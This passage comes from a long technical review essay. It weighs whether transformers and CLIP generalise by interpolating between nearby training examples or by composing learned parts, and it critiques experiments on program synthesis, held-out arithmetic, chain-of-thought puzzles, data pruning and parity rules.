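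The study's supplement mistakenly gives *x* and √(*x* × *x*) as an example of equivalent programs. For negative inputs the square root gives −*x*, and between −10 and 10 their outputs have a correlation of 0. The mistake doesn't affect the experiment, because a computer decided which programs were equivalent by running them.

### Changing how often programs occur

Voigt and colleagues drew three pairs of training and test sets from the 7 million programs to test density generalisation, which is a model's ability to cope when the possible inputs stay the same but their frequencies change. For the semantic sets, they selected each program with probability proportional to its average distance from its five nearest neighbours in semantic space, which favoured programs with unusual behaviour. They favoured unusual structures in the same way for the syntactic sets. For the diverse sets, they sampled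 evenly across the different functions and included different ways of writing them.

They then tested each model on all three test sets, with these results for a single attempt:

| Training set | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Semantic | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Syntactic | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

Diverse training gave about 19% on every kind of test. Semantic training gave the highest score on its own kind of test, but only about 10% on the others. *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis* (Shin, Kant and colleagues, 2019) had already found that some ways of generating training examples made neural networks generalise poorly to certain other distributions.

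The scores in each column come from the same test problems, so differences in difficulty can't explain why semantic training led to a score of 30.5% on the semantic test and diverse training to 18.9%. The training distribution clearly matters, as both accounts predict. A model that blends nearby training examples has better ones to use when the training set resembles the test, while a model that composes programs gets more practice with the parts it needs. Any model that can't fully work out the answer from the numbers will also do better if it has learned which programs are likely.

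The semantic sets may also lack some functions that the other sets contain, rather than differing only in how often each function appears. If five other programs have the same outputs as a given program, its average distance from its five nearest neighbours is zero, and so is its chance of selection. Taken literally, the sampling rule therefore excludes every function that appears in the list in six or more versions. These missing functions could explain some of the semantic model's trouble on the other tests.

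### Testing outside the training region

Support generalisation means succeeding outside the support. To measure it, Voigt and colleagues found the centre of each space and drew a boundary around it that enclosed 80% of the programs. They trained models only on programs inside the boundary, then tested them on new programs from inside and outside. They call the inside test interpolation and the outside test extrapolation, but they don't define these terms by the convex hull.

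| Space used for the boundary | Attempts | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 1 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Semantic | 10 | 35.9% | 36.6% |
| Syntactic | 1 | 18.8% | 13.0% |
| Syntactic | 10 | 41.6% | 30.5% |

The drop of "over 30%" in the paper's abstract is relative, since 13.0 is about 30% less than 18.8. In absolute terms, the model solved 5.8 fewer problems per hundred.

The semantic result suggests that the models do more than retrieve programs. Two programs that compute the same function have the same position in semantic space, so they are on the same side of the boundary. The training set therefore contained no program with the same behaviour as any program in the outside test. A model that copied the training program with the most similar outputs would have scored 0%. The transformers scored 13.1%, which means that they wrote new programs for functions that no training program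 computed.

They also did as well on functions outside the boundary as on those inside it, for which the training set could contain a different program. The functions outside may have been slightly easier to identify, which would hide a small drop in performance caused by unfamiliarity.

Unfamiliar behaviour does lower accuracy in some tasks, though. In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation*, Webb and Ramapuram (2026) trained a transformer with 280 million weights on programs in a small language for whole-number arithmetic. In one task, the model had to write the symbol that correctly compared two numbers a program had computed. It was right every time when the numbers were in its training range, but only 46% of the time when they were equal and outside that range.

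The syntactic result is harder to interpret because programs on opposite sides of the syntactic boundary can compute the same function. A model can pass the outside test by writing a familiar program instead of an unfamiliar one, so the 13.0% may overstate how often the models wrote unfamiliar structures. A program just outside the boundary can also be very close to a training program just inside it, although the outside programs were farther from the training data overall.

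Voigt and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the shortest program for each function, to remove the duplicates. The best pass@1 score fell from 30.5% to 2.4%. They take this as confirmation that the models had relied on the alternative versions. They may be right, but they had also cut the training set from 1 million programs to 100,000, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from each change.

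The pattern outside the boundary was similar to the main experiment's. With ten attempts, the score fell from 3.7% inside the boundary to 1.6% outside in the syntactic test, but rose from 1.3% to 1.6% in the semantic test. With a single attempt, the models solved only one to four problems in a thousand, too few to conclude much.

### Larger models and more attempts

Accuracy rose log-linearly with training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points. Voigt and colleagues see this as a sign of a basic limit in the transformer design, and they recommend combining transformers with search methods that try out new structures.

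A trend among models with two to eight layers is weak evidence about much larger ones, though the limit may be real. The trend also doesn't help decide between blending and composition, because the same kind of curve appeared inside and outside the training region. Havrilla and Liao's theory also predicts diminishing returns for any method that approximates a smooth function, including on familiar data.

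Voigt and colleagues also emphasise that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures widened with larger models and more attempts. Between one attempt and ten, the gap grew from 5.8 to 11.1 percentage points, but the relative drop shrank from about 30% to 27%. When both scores rise, the gap can grow even though the model loses a smaller share of its successes.

### Nearest neighbours of solved and failed problems

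The most direct evidence for the distance claim comes from comparing the problems the models solved with those they failed. Voigt and colleagues found the nearest training program to each test program in each space. When the test programs came from a different distribution from the training data, the solved ones were, on average, closer to their nearest training programs than the failed ones were. The researchers concluded that generalisation in this setting works as "fuzzy behavioral retrieval".

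There was practically no such difference on the diverse test set. They attribute this to diverse training covering both spaces so well that nearly every test program has a close neighbour. This is reasonable, since distance can't predict success where it hardly varies. But a close neighbour was not enough for success. The model with diverse training failed about 81% of these problems on a single attempt, even though most had training programs nearby.

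The difference on the other test sets is also only a difference between averages. A few failed programs very far from the training data could raise the average distance for all the failures, even if distance made no difference to the rest. Accuracy at each distance would be more informative, especially for problems of similar difficulty.

### Distance or difficulty

Programs far from the training data may be harder to get right, just as badly written digits are harder to recognize. Suppose a model solves 40% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, regardless of their distance from the training data. If 80% of nearby problems are easy but only 20% of distant ones are, the model will solve 34% of the nearby problems and 16% of the distant ones. Accuracy falls by more than half even though distance itself has no effect. Comparing nearby and distant problems of equal difficulty would reveal this.

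Some researchers use "out-of-distribution" for both unfamiliar problems and harder ones. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), which studies deductive reasoning in language models, labels problems out-of-distribution when they are harder than the training problems. With that definition, we can't tell from a fall in accuracy whether unfamiliarity or difficulty caused it.

Difficulty and unfamiliarity can have different effects. *OODBench* (2026) compared how much accuracy nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text, lost on hard examples and on out-of-distribution ones. The variance between models was 4.6 times as large for the losses on hard examples. Nine models is a small sample, but the result suggests that hard examples and unfamiliar ones are not simply the same examples.

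Program length is the obvious measure of difficulty in the program-writing experiment. According to the supplement, the proportion of problems solved in the main experiment was roughly stable across lengths, although success is also described there as skewed towards shorter programs. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference in success between near and distant problems. In the repeat with one program per function, however, longer programs failed more often.

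Programs of the same length can differ in difficulty. A function whose curve looks like thousands of others is hard to identify exactly, and a close match counts as a failure. Many failed answers were close. In the main experiment, only 20 to 26 problems per thousand failed because of invalid code, and the best wrong answers often had a mean squared error between 0.001 and 0.01. Voigt and colleagues did not adjust for how easily a function could be confused with others.

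Earlier work by the same research group gives a good example of how difficulty can look like memorisation. In *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 86 million weights to find formulas, often with several variables, from data points. They tested it on 119 formulas from physics, about 51% of which were in its training data. The formulas it had trained on made up 82.6% of those it recovered, so it was about four and a half times as likely to recover a formula if it had trained on it.

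They interpret this as strong evidence for memorisation, but the training data came from a systematic list of small formulas, so the physics formulas missing from it were probably longer on average. In a fairer comparison, using formulas from the same source, the model recovered 15% of the formulas it had trained on and 13% of those it hadn't. A model that mainly retrieved stored formulas should have done much better on the ones it had trained on.

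The 2025 paper also reports results for existing formula-finding transformers. On data within the numerical range of their training, the best of them solved nearly 80% of formulas with up to four operators, about 40% of those with five to eight, and almost none of the longer ones. Differences this large could easily hide an effect of distance from the training set in a study that didn't compare problems of equal length.

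Testing the same formulas on different data points gives stronger evidence that familiarity matters. A transformer called NeSymReS recovered 31% of formulas when the data points came from the range it had trained on, and 4% when they came from outside it. PySR, a search program that needs no training, fell only from 45% to 40%, so the new data can't have been much harder to work with. The nearest-neighbour comparison has no such control for difficulty.

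But Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues also found that rescaling the inputs to a standard size could remove the drop. Without rescaling, recovery by their own model fell from 35% inside the range to 9% outside. With rescaling, it was 23% in both cases. The unfamiliar size of the numbers had caused most of the drop. The rescaled model did worse on familiar data and still failed on some kinds of formula outside the range, including those with sines and cosines.

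### Retrieving, blending or composing

Retrieval alone can't explain success on functions with no counterpart in the training data. Blending is harder to rule out, because Voigt and colleagues never say how a model would blend two programs. Averaging 84 and 86 gives 85, but there is no obvious way to average the programs exp(*x* + *x*) and sin(*x* + *x*). A model might take a close neighbour's code and change one part. If that counts as blending, then blending is very close to combining learned parts.

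In the supplement, Voigt and colleagues compare the models to a curve fitted through data points, which is accurate near the points but becomes less so beyond them. This analogy fits the drop in accuracy for unfamiliar structures, but it fits the semantic result much less well, since accuracy in that test stayed level beyond the training region. They explain the semantic result by suggesting that a model can break an unfamiliar behaviour down and match it to familiar structures, which is nearly the same as the composition account.

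Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "from first principles". The composition account doesn't require models to work from first principles, and the models apparently did combine learned parts some of the time, though they were worse at arranging those parts in unfamiliar ways. The experiment therefore supports a limited version of the composition account at least as well as it supports blending. It offers little support for the stronger claim that transformers can assemble any structure once they have learned the pieces. The post *Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that training searches for simple, compositional algorithms, and a strong supporter of that proposal would have expected higher scores on such small programs.

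The models' size is another reason for caution. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues studied a simplified transformer that decides which points in a network are connected. They proved that a model with *L* layers can do this by a general algorithm as long as every two connected points are joined by a route of at most 3^*L* steps. Whether training finds the algorithm depends on whether most of the training examples are within that limit. By analogy, a small model might rely on rough resemblance to its training programs because too many of them are too hard for it, while a larger model trained on the same programs might learn a general method.

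The models also had to write each program without intermediate reasoning. Current language models can usually work through a problem in writing, and coding systems can run a program and correct it. Voigt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test models that reason step by step. Even so, they suggest that large language models' high scores on coding tests often reflect training sets so vast that almost every test problem has a close neighbour. That may be true of some tests, but showing it would take evidence from those models' training data, which a study of small arithmetic programs can't provide. There seems to be no published reply or follow-up as of December 2026.

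The study also does not establish that close neighbours cause success. The density test changed which training programs surrounded each problem by replacing the whole training set, which also changed how often each part appeared in training. To isolate the effect of close neighbours, researchers have to remove only the examples nearest to a problem, retrain the model and test it on the same problem.

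## Experiments that remove the nearest training examples

Suppose a model solves 47 + 38 when its training data includes similar sums, but fails when researchers retrain it without them. The difficulty of the sum can't explain the failure. But this doesn't prove the model was interpolating between similar sums, because removing those sums may also remove information that any method would need.

### Holes in arithmetic

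Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) made the first clear use of this method on transformers in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*. They chose five tasks: adding numbers from 0 to 99, adding in base 9, adding modulo 113 (where totals wrap round to 0 after 112), calculating *a* + 2*b* + 3, and working out how many rabbits and chickens are on a farm from the number of heads and legs. In most of their experiments, they fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2 with 124 million weights on each task.

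GPT-2 trained on a random 70% of the problems answered all the others correctly. For addition, a second training set left out every sum in which both numbers were between 40 and 60. This removed only 441 of the 10,000 sums, so the training set was larger than in the random split. GPT-2 still solved the removed sums near the edges of that range, but it failed on those in the middle. Similar removals also lowered accuracy on the other four tasks.

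The hole remained when they evened out how often each number appeared in training and when they used numbers up to 499 with a proportionally larger square. It disappeared when they removed only the sums with both numbers between 45 and 55.

GPT-2 clearly needed fairly close examples. Hu and colleagues call this "case-based reasoning", which they define as dependence on similar examples, without claiming that the model looks those examples up. Simple blending wouldn't cause failures inside the removed square in ordinary addition, because averaging sums from opposite sides of the square gives the right answers. The failures therefore count against this kind of averaging as well as against a fully learned rule. Gray later avoided this ambiguity by withholding rules that the neighbouring examples contradict.

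Modular addition is a better test because the jump from 112 to 0 runs through the middle of the removed square. The sums 45 + 56 and 67 + 56, on either side of 56 + 56, have the answers 101 and 10. Their average is 55.5, but the correct answer to 56 + 56 is 112. A model that simply averaged nearby training examples would therefore fail there.

### Missing steps

Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write out the addition digit by digit before giving the answer, a technique called a scratchpad. With the larger squares, the scratchpad greatly improved accuracy and split the single hole into separate triangles. With the numbers from 40 to 60 removed, the model could add 42 and 43 but not 47 and 48.

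The second sum requires the step 4 + 4 + 1. This step appears nowhere in the training data, because the units column never receives a carry and the removed square contains every sum with a 4 in both tens places. The step 4 + 4 without a carry does appear, in the units column of sums such as 14 + 24. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models succeed when every step has appeared in training and fail otherwise, which they interpret as mechanical recitation.

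That pattern is close to what the composition account predicts for a model that is missing a part. The model solved 42 + 43, a sum with no close neighbours in the training data, so it combined familiar steps. Hu and colleagues say that a fair test must leave everything needed to learn the rule in the training data, but they only made sure that every token appeared there, not every step.

Missing steps don't explain all the failures, though. The larger triangle seems to cover all the removed sums with totals of 100 or more. It would then include 52 + 53, whose steps all appear in training, although 5 + 5 appears only in the units column. With the smallest square, the scratchpad models also did worse than models that answered directly, even though training still included sums such as 44 + 47, which use the step 4 + 4 + 1. The models apparently sometimes reused steps across columns.

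A larger model made similar mistakes. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a network with 7 billion weights, from scratch on base-9 addition, leaving out every problem in which both numbers were between 280 and 420 in decimal. In base 9, the model correctly answered 788 for 400 + 388, but it gave 500 instead of 800 for 400 + 400, and 501 instead of 801 for 400 + 401.

They attribute these errors to reliance on similar sums. But the closest training sum to 400 + 400 was 340 + 400 = 740, so blending nearby sums should have given something much nearer 740 than 500. In 400 + 401, only the first digit of the answer was wrong. All base-9 numbers from 400 to 488 lie in the removed range, so no training sum had a 4 in both hundreds places. The model had probably learned to add digit by digit, but not what 4 + 4 makes in the hundreds column.

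### Training past the point of a perfect fit

Small transformers sometimes learn modular addition long after they have fitted their training data perfectly, which is called grokking. Researchers have found circuits inside such networks that add numbers by treating them as angles. Hu and colleagues tested whether these networks also depend on nearby examples. They removed a square from the addition table for modulo 59, about 8% of the problems, and trained five one-layer transformers on the rest for 20,000 passes through the data. Accuracy on the removed problems rose after the networks had fitted the training data, but the networks still failed on parts of the square. The same setup reached 100% accuracy when trained on a random 80% of the problems.

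The networks read each number as a single token, and every number still appeared in many training problems, so missing digits can't explain these holes. A network that had learned the right angle for every number would have solved the problems in the holes too. The failures are good evidence that a method which looks like a general rule on a random test set can depend on training examples from every region.

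But the design of the network also matters. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FANformer*, added sine and cosine functions to the attention step of a transformer. They pretrained a version with 1.1 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of general text, then repeated the removal test on modular addition and on *a* + 2*b* + 3. An ordinary transformer of similar size, OLMo-1B, scored close to zero in the middle of the square. FANformer showed no obvious drop in accuracy there on either task.

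Dong and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency to learn rules. The result for *a* + 2*b* + 3 is weak evidence of that, because a straight line drawn across the square also gives the right answers. The modular result is more informative, although the network's designers had built in sines and cosines, which help with numbers that wrap round. Still, both models were trained with the same square removed, so removing those examples doesn't necessarily produce the hole.

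### Pretrained models and explicit rules

General pretraining can also shrink the hole. Llama-2-7B trained from scratch on base-9 addition with small numbers scored 92% on a random split and 30% inside the removed square. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained version instead, there was no obvious hole. It also solved 92% of four-digit sums and 51% of six-digit sums, both longer than the sums in its fine-tuning data. When they wrote the digits as the letters A to I, the hole returned, so the model's skill depended on familiar notation.

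GPT-3.5, a larger OpenAI model, did much better. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it on base-9 addition with numbers below 700, removing all the problems in which both numbers were between 200 and 500. It scored 97.5% on the removed problems, compared with 99.98% when the test problems were chosen at random.

They attribute the remaining gap to case-based reasoning and suggest that stronger models can use more distant cases. The gap is real, but a sum in the middle of this square differs from every training sum by more than 150 in at least one number. If examples that far away still count as similar cases, the removal test can hardly provide evidence against interpolation. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 mostly used a general method, possibly with help from base-9 sums in its original training data.

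Hu and colleagues then tried to teach models a rule directly, using a method called rule-following fine-tuning. The prompt contains a short program for column addition, and the model learns to recite each line when applying it and to write out the changing values. Hu and colleagues trained models this way to add numbers with one to five digits, then tested them on longer numbers.

After more than 100,000 training examples, Llama-2-7B was still 91% accurate on nine-digit sums, while the scratchpad version scored below 40%. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 examples to exceed 95% accuracy on twelve-digit sums. Most of its errors were small slips, such as removing two digits from a list instead of one, rather than choosing the wrong line of the program.

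No average of five-digit sums gives a twelve-digit total, so these models were applying a procedure to inputs outside the range of their fine-tuning data. That is strong evidence for the weaker version of the composition account. It doesn't show that a model will find such a rule unaided, because the researchers supplied it. Removing the program from the prompt made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply when the model no longer wrote out the program's lines as it worked. Writing out the rule at each step therefore seems to matter more than having it in the prompt.

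### Written-out reasoning away from the training data

Written-out reasoning can also fail badly when the training data are narrow. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained transformers from scratch on puzzles about strings of letters. One operation, rotation, replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Another, shift, moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. A typical problem names two operations, and the model writes the intermediate string, a simple chain of thought, before the answer.

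The models scored 100% when the test used the same pairs of operations as the training data. Zhao and colleagues then tested pairs that were missing from training. They later added a third operation, reversal, which turns APPL into LPPA.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
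| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift–reverse, reverse–shift, shift–shift | reverse–reverse | 100% | 9.2% |
| shift–reverse, reverse–shift, reverse–reverse | shift–shift | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| shift–reverse | reverse–shift | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, the model had seen rotation as both the first and the second operation, but it still couldn't rotate twice. It rotated the string correctly, then usually finished as though the second operation were a shift. Even the 0.01% may be coincidence, because rotation and shift give the same result for 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings (about 0.006%), such as ANAN.

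In the third row, the model gave the right answers but the wrong intermediate strings. It had learned only to rotate and then shift, and it did the same when asked to shift and then rotate. Its answers were still right because the two operations give the same result in either order. Someone who checked only the answers would have thought the model could handle the new order.

This is a failure to combine learned parts, but the training data did little to favor the general rule over a shortcut. In the first row's training data, whenever the first instruction is "rotate", the second is a shift, so a model could ignore the second instruction in those cases and still get every training example right. With only three pairs to learn from, a transformer may learn this shortcut, even though following both instructions would fit the data just as well.

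The models quickly learned a previously unseen pair when it made up about 0.015% of the data used for further training, which would be about 70 examples in a training set containing every four-letter string once. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models need similar patterns in their training data. But 70 strings are too few to provide close neighbours for hundreds of thousands of others, so the models must have learned something general about the pair.

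Some of the other tests provide weaker evidence about composition. A model trained without the rotation label could not have learned the label's meaning, so the composition account also predicts failure. The same applies to letters that never appeared in training. Failures on familiar letters in an unfamiliar order are stronger evidence against composition, and accuracy fell to zero on those tests too.

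Length also had a large effect. Models trained only on four-letter strings got no strings of two, three, five or six letters completely right, often because they added or dropped letters to match the training length. Training on text grouped into segments of varying length improved the results.

Zhao and colleagues repeated several tests with two existing language models, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 14 billion. After fine-tuning on some pairs of operations, both scored 100% on those pairs, but on an unseen pair Llama scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. After fine-tuning on two-operation problems, both scored 0% on one-operation problems. On three-operation problems, Llama scored 0% and Qwen 0.26%.

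They also changed the format by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question. At a noise level of 5%, Llama's accuracy fell from 100% to 32% and Qwen's to 10%. At 30%, both were close to zero. These numbers are hard to interpret because deleting a letter from the string creates a different problem. If the original answer was still scored as correct, no method of reasoning could reliably produce it.

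### What small models show about large ones

Zhao and colleagues trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights from scratch and found similar failures at every size. They conclude that the gap between training and test data matters more than model size. But they didn't vary the range of tasks in the same way. Training on only three pairs of operations does no more to discourage the shortcut in a large network than in a small one. Large language models learn from text that combines an enormous number of operations in different orders, so such shortcuts should fail more often during training.

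The fine-tuning tests on Llama and Qwen are also inconclusive. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of problems can teach a model to produce one fixed pattern, even if it could have followed the instructions had they been clearly explained. The tests show that broad pretraining doesn't prevent a model from learning such a shortcut, but they don't establish that its ordinary reasoning consists of shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their puzzles lack the richness of natural language.

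Their mathematical argument has a similar limit. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(log(1/δ)/(2*n*)),

where *B* is the largest possible error on one example, *n* is the number of training examples, and Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. Like the bound for smooth functions, this is only an upper limit on the error. Once Δ reaches ½, the limit is at least *B*, which the error can't exceed anyway.

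Written steps can sometimes take a model beyond its training distribution. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) treats learning as achievable even when the training and test inputs have no overlap. Rule-following fine-tuning is a practical example, since twelve-digit sums lie outside the training distribution but each written step is familiar. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that the format of the chain of thought also affected how well models that take both images and text planned routes on familiar and unfamiliar maps.

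### Position encoding and variety in the training data

Failures on longer problems may come from how a network represents the order of its tokens. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) separated this from the effect of longer inputs by keeping the input at 256 tokens and changing only the distance between the tokens that the model had to connect. This distance is measured within the prompt, not from the training data. In most tests of length generalisation, by contrast, a longer problem puts tokens in positions the model never used in training.

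The transformers had to copy ten numbers after a delay filled with random numbers. In a harder version, they had to copy only the even numbers. The delay during training was between 15 and 25 tokens. A model that had learned to find the marked numbers and copy them would succeed after any delay that fit in the input.

They compared three ways of handling token position. RoPE, the usual choice in large language models, rotates a token's internal numbers by an amount that depends on its position. ALiBi weakens attention to more distant tokens. The third network had no explicit position encoding, so its only information about order came from the rule that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

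All three networks were accurate at the delays used in training. Outside that range, accuracy fell fastest with RoPE, and the network without position encoding usually did best. The training data and the test were the same for all three, so distance from the training data can't fully explain the failures. Some of what looks like reliance on nearby examples may instead come from a design that makes the general rule hard to learn.

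Nevermann and Gros trained models on delays from 0 up to a maximum of 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50. A wider range led to more success beyond the maximum, but the extra success grew more slowly than the range. Models that had learned the fully general rule would have succeeded at every delay.

Adding a second kind of copying task to the training, with its own range of delays, mostly made RoPE models worse outside the training range. The other two kinds of model often improved at moderate distances and got worse at larger ones. More varied training therefore doesn't automatically produce a more general method.

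### Removing similar images and whole styles

The largest removal experiments used CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The version tested processes images with a transformer. It recognises objects in sketches and paintings much better than earlier networks trained on ImageNet's photographs. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) asked whether this is because CLIP's training data contain images very similar to the test images.

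The training data came from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. The researchers measured the similarity between test and training images in the embedding space of another CLIP model and found that it correlated strongly with accuracy. CLIP correctly classified 69% of test sketches with near-duplicates in LAION, but only 35% of those whose nearest neighbours were least similar.

To test whether the close neighbours caused this difference, they measured how similar each test sketch was to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet. Their training set combined about 200 million LAION images with ImageNet, and they removed every image that was more similar to a test sketch than that sketch's nearest ImageNet neighbour. This removed 8.3 million images. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images, and repeated the experiment for ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, cartoons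 and other depictions.

| Training data | Sketches | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without close neighbours of the sketches | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without close neighbours of ImageNet-R | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without close neighbours of six test sets | 44.1% | 67.9% |

CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell by only 5.4 percentage points. An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to classify about 14% of the sketches correctly, so CLIP kept most of its advantage. The close neighbours had helped, but far less than the correlation might suggest.

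This result counts against the idea that CLIP succeeds mainly because of its nearest training examples. It doesn't rule out interpolation in general, because a collection of nearly 200 million images can contain many more moderately similar images than ImageNet does, even when its nearest image is no closer to a test image.

A later experiment removed a whole visual style from the training data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They used it to select 57 million natural images from LAION and trained CLIP on those alone. For comparison, they trained CLIP on 57 million random LAION images, which included renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

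| Training images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural images | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 57 million random images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When the training data contained no renditions, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, although accuracy on natural images was slightly higher. The amount of training data was the same, so the missing renditions must explain most of the drop.

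The two studies gave different results because they removed different images. The 2023 study removed images especially close to the test images, but about 11 million renditions remained in its most heavily pruned training set. A model could still learn what dogs look like from photographs and what sketches look like from drawings of other things. The 2024 study removed almost every example from which a model could learn about sketches.

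The later result weakens the claim that CLIP can handle an entirely unfamiliar style. It does less to weaken the composition account, which also requires a model to have learned the parts. There is some sign that knowledge carried over between the styles, since models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. But CLIP could also have been blending the renditions that remained after the first round of pruning, so the 2023 paper left open whether it can combine an object with a style. A more direct test would remove every sketch of a dog but keep photographs of dogs and sketches of other animals.

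## Experiments where neighbours mislead or known skills must be combined

After researchers remove a test image's closest neighbours, many moderately similar images remain, and most of them have the same label as the test image. Predicting the parity of a string of bits is a cleaner test, because the closest strings all have the opposite parity. A string has parity 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s, and parity 0 otherwise. Suppose the training data contain every three-bit string except 101, whose parity is 0.

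| Bits that differ from 101 | Training strings | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001, 111, 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 000, 011, 110 | 0 |
| 3 | 010 | 1 |

If each training string votes for its own parity, with weight *w*₁, *w*₂ or *w*₃ when it differs from the withheld string in one, two or three bits, the votes for 1 total 3*w*₁ + *w*₃ and the votes for 0 total 3*w*₂. As long as closer strings count at least as much as more distant ones, *w*₁ is at least as large as *w*₂, so the right answer, 0, can't win. It can only tie, when *w*₁ = *w*₂ and *w*₃ = 0. The right answer can't win for any other withheld string either, since changing one bit always changes the parity.

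Gray extends the proof to strings of any length *n*. If the weight falls as *r*^*d*, where *d* is the number of differing bits and *r* is between 0 and 1, the votes for the right answer minus the votes for the wrong one equal (1 − *r*)^*n* − 1, which is negative. Gray also proves that the usual forms of kernel regression fail, and so do decision trees. A tree groups strings by fixing some of their bits, and every group of two or more strings contains equal numbers of each parity. When one string is withheld, the remaining strings in its group with the wrong answer outnumber those with the right answer by one.

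### A transformer that recovers the missing entry

Gray trained small two-layer transformers on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. Each cell holds 0 or 1, and its next value is the parity of its current value and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict four steps ahead from 20,000 random starting rows. In each run, Gray chose one of the eight three-cell patterns and ignored the model's predictions wherever it occurred, so the model got no direct training on what follows that pattern.

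Later steps still reveal the hidden value. In the row 0010100, the middle cell and its neighbours form the pattern 101. After one step, the second and third cells are both 1. At the next step, the third cell becomes the parity of 1, 1 and the hidden value. That cell is 0 in the training data, so the hidden value must be 0. A model that had guessed 1 would get the third cell wrong and be corrected. Because the model's probabilities for one step were its input for the next, that correction could pass back to the first step and change its prediction for the hidden pattern.

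After 50 passes through the data, only 8 of 80 runs had recovered the missing entry, which Gray defines as at least 70% accuracy on it. All eight successes came from two patterns, with four in ten runs for each. Gray then trained models for 220 passes on the six patterns with no successes, and 47 of those 60 runs recovered the entry. For four of the six patterns, every run succeeded. The best models reached 100% accuracy.

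Only two rules fit the seven visible entries, so choosing between them at random would be right half the time. The short runs did much worse. Accuracy on the hidden pattern typically stayed near zero until the model got about 85% of the visible cells right, and then rose sharply. The models apparently first produced the answer that the neighbours suggest and changed it only when its consequences became noticeable. This somewhat supports the default claim.

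For the main control, Gray used a different rule, which looks at five cells and so has 32 patterns, and hid eight of the patterns. All ten runs succeeded with four-step training, but only one in ten did when Gray rounded each prediction to 0 or 1 before passing it on. No run succeeded when the model predicted only one step. Average accuracy in those runs was 63.1%, about what a model would get by always giving the most common hidden answer. This was expected, since single steps contain no information about the hidden answers, but it confirms that the answers hadn't leaked into training some other way.

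Gray also examined two models that had recovered the parity rule perfectly. Writing *L*, *C* and *R* for the left, centre and right cells, the parity is

*L* + *C* + *R* − 2*LC* − 2*LR* − 2*CR* + 4*LCR*.

A formula of this form fitted the models' outputs exactly, with large terms for the products. Any function of three bits can be written this way, so the fit confirms what the models compute but not how they compute it. In other measurements, the right answer could not be read out after the first layer but could be read out fully after the second, while information about the neighbouring cells began to arrive in the first. This suggests that the first layer gathers the bits and the second computes their parity.

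### How far the parity result reaches

The transformers could have learned the eighth entry from its effects, without noticing that the other seven follow the parity rule. A plain table with eight adjustable entries, trained through the same four steps, should also recover the missing entry, because later mistakes would push it towards the right value.

Gray's proof that one transformer layer can carry out any three-cell rule also relies on a table. Attention copies the two neighbouring bits to each position. If 0 is coded as −1, eight units can each compute max(0, ±*L* ± *C* ± *R* − 2) with a different choice of signs. The sum of the three terms is 3 when the signs match the pattern and at most 1 otherwise, so exactly one unit responds. The network then outputs the answer stored for that unit. This proves that a transformer can represent the rule, but a network can store eight answers without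 understanding parity.

The test rows were also random, drawn from the same distribution as the training rows. The hidden pattern was unusual because its label was missing, not because it was far from the training data. The experiment therefore has little bearing on the claim that transformers succeed only near their training data.

After the two transformer layers, neighbours do predict the answer. A random forest (a collection of decision trees) got the hidden pattern right 94–100% of the time when it used the network's internal numbers for a single cell, compared with 0% when it used the original three bits. But the layers had already computed the parity, so calling this interpolation would mean waiting until after training to choose the space in which to measure distance.

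The result still refutes the impossibility claim, but it doesn't show what large language models usually do. Gray suggests that ordinary text contains far more indirect evidence about hidden rules, in proofs, programs and worked calculations, but acknowledges that it is also noisier. Even the tiny models failed when too many patterns were hidden. With the five-cell rule, all ten runs succeeded when 14 of the 32 patterns were hidden, but none did when 16 were.

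### Withholding a pair of operators

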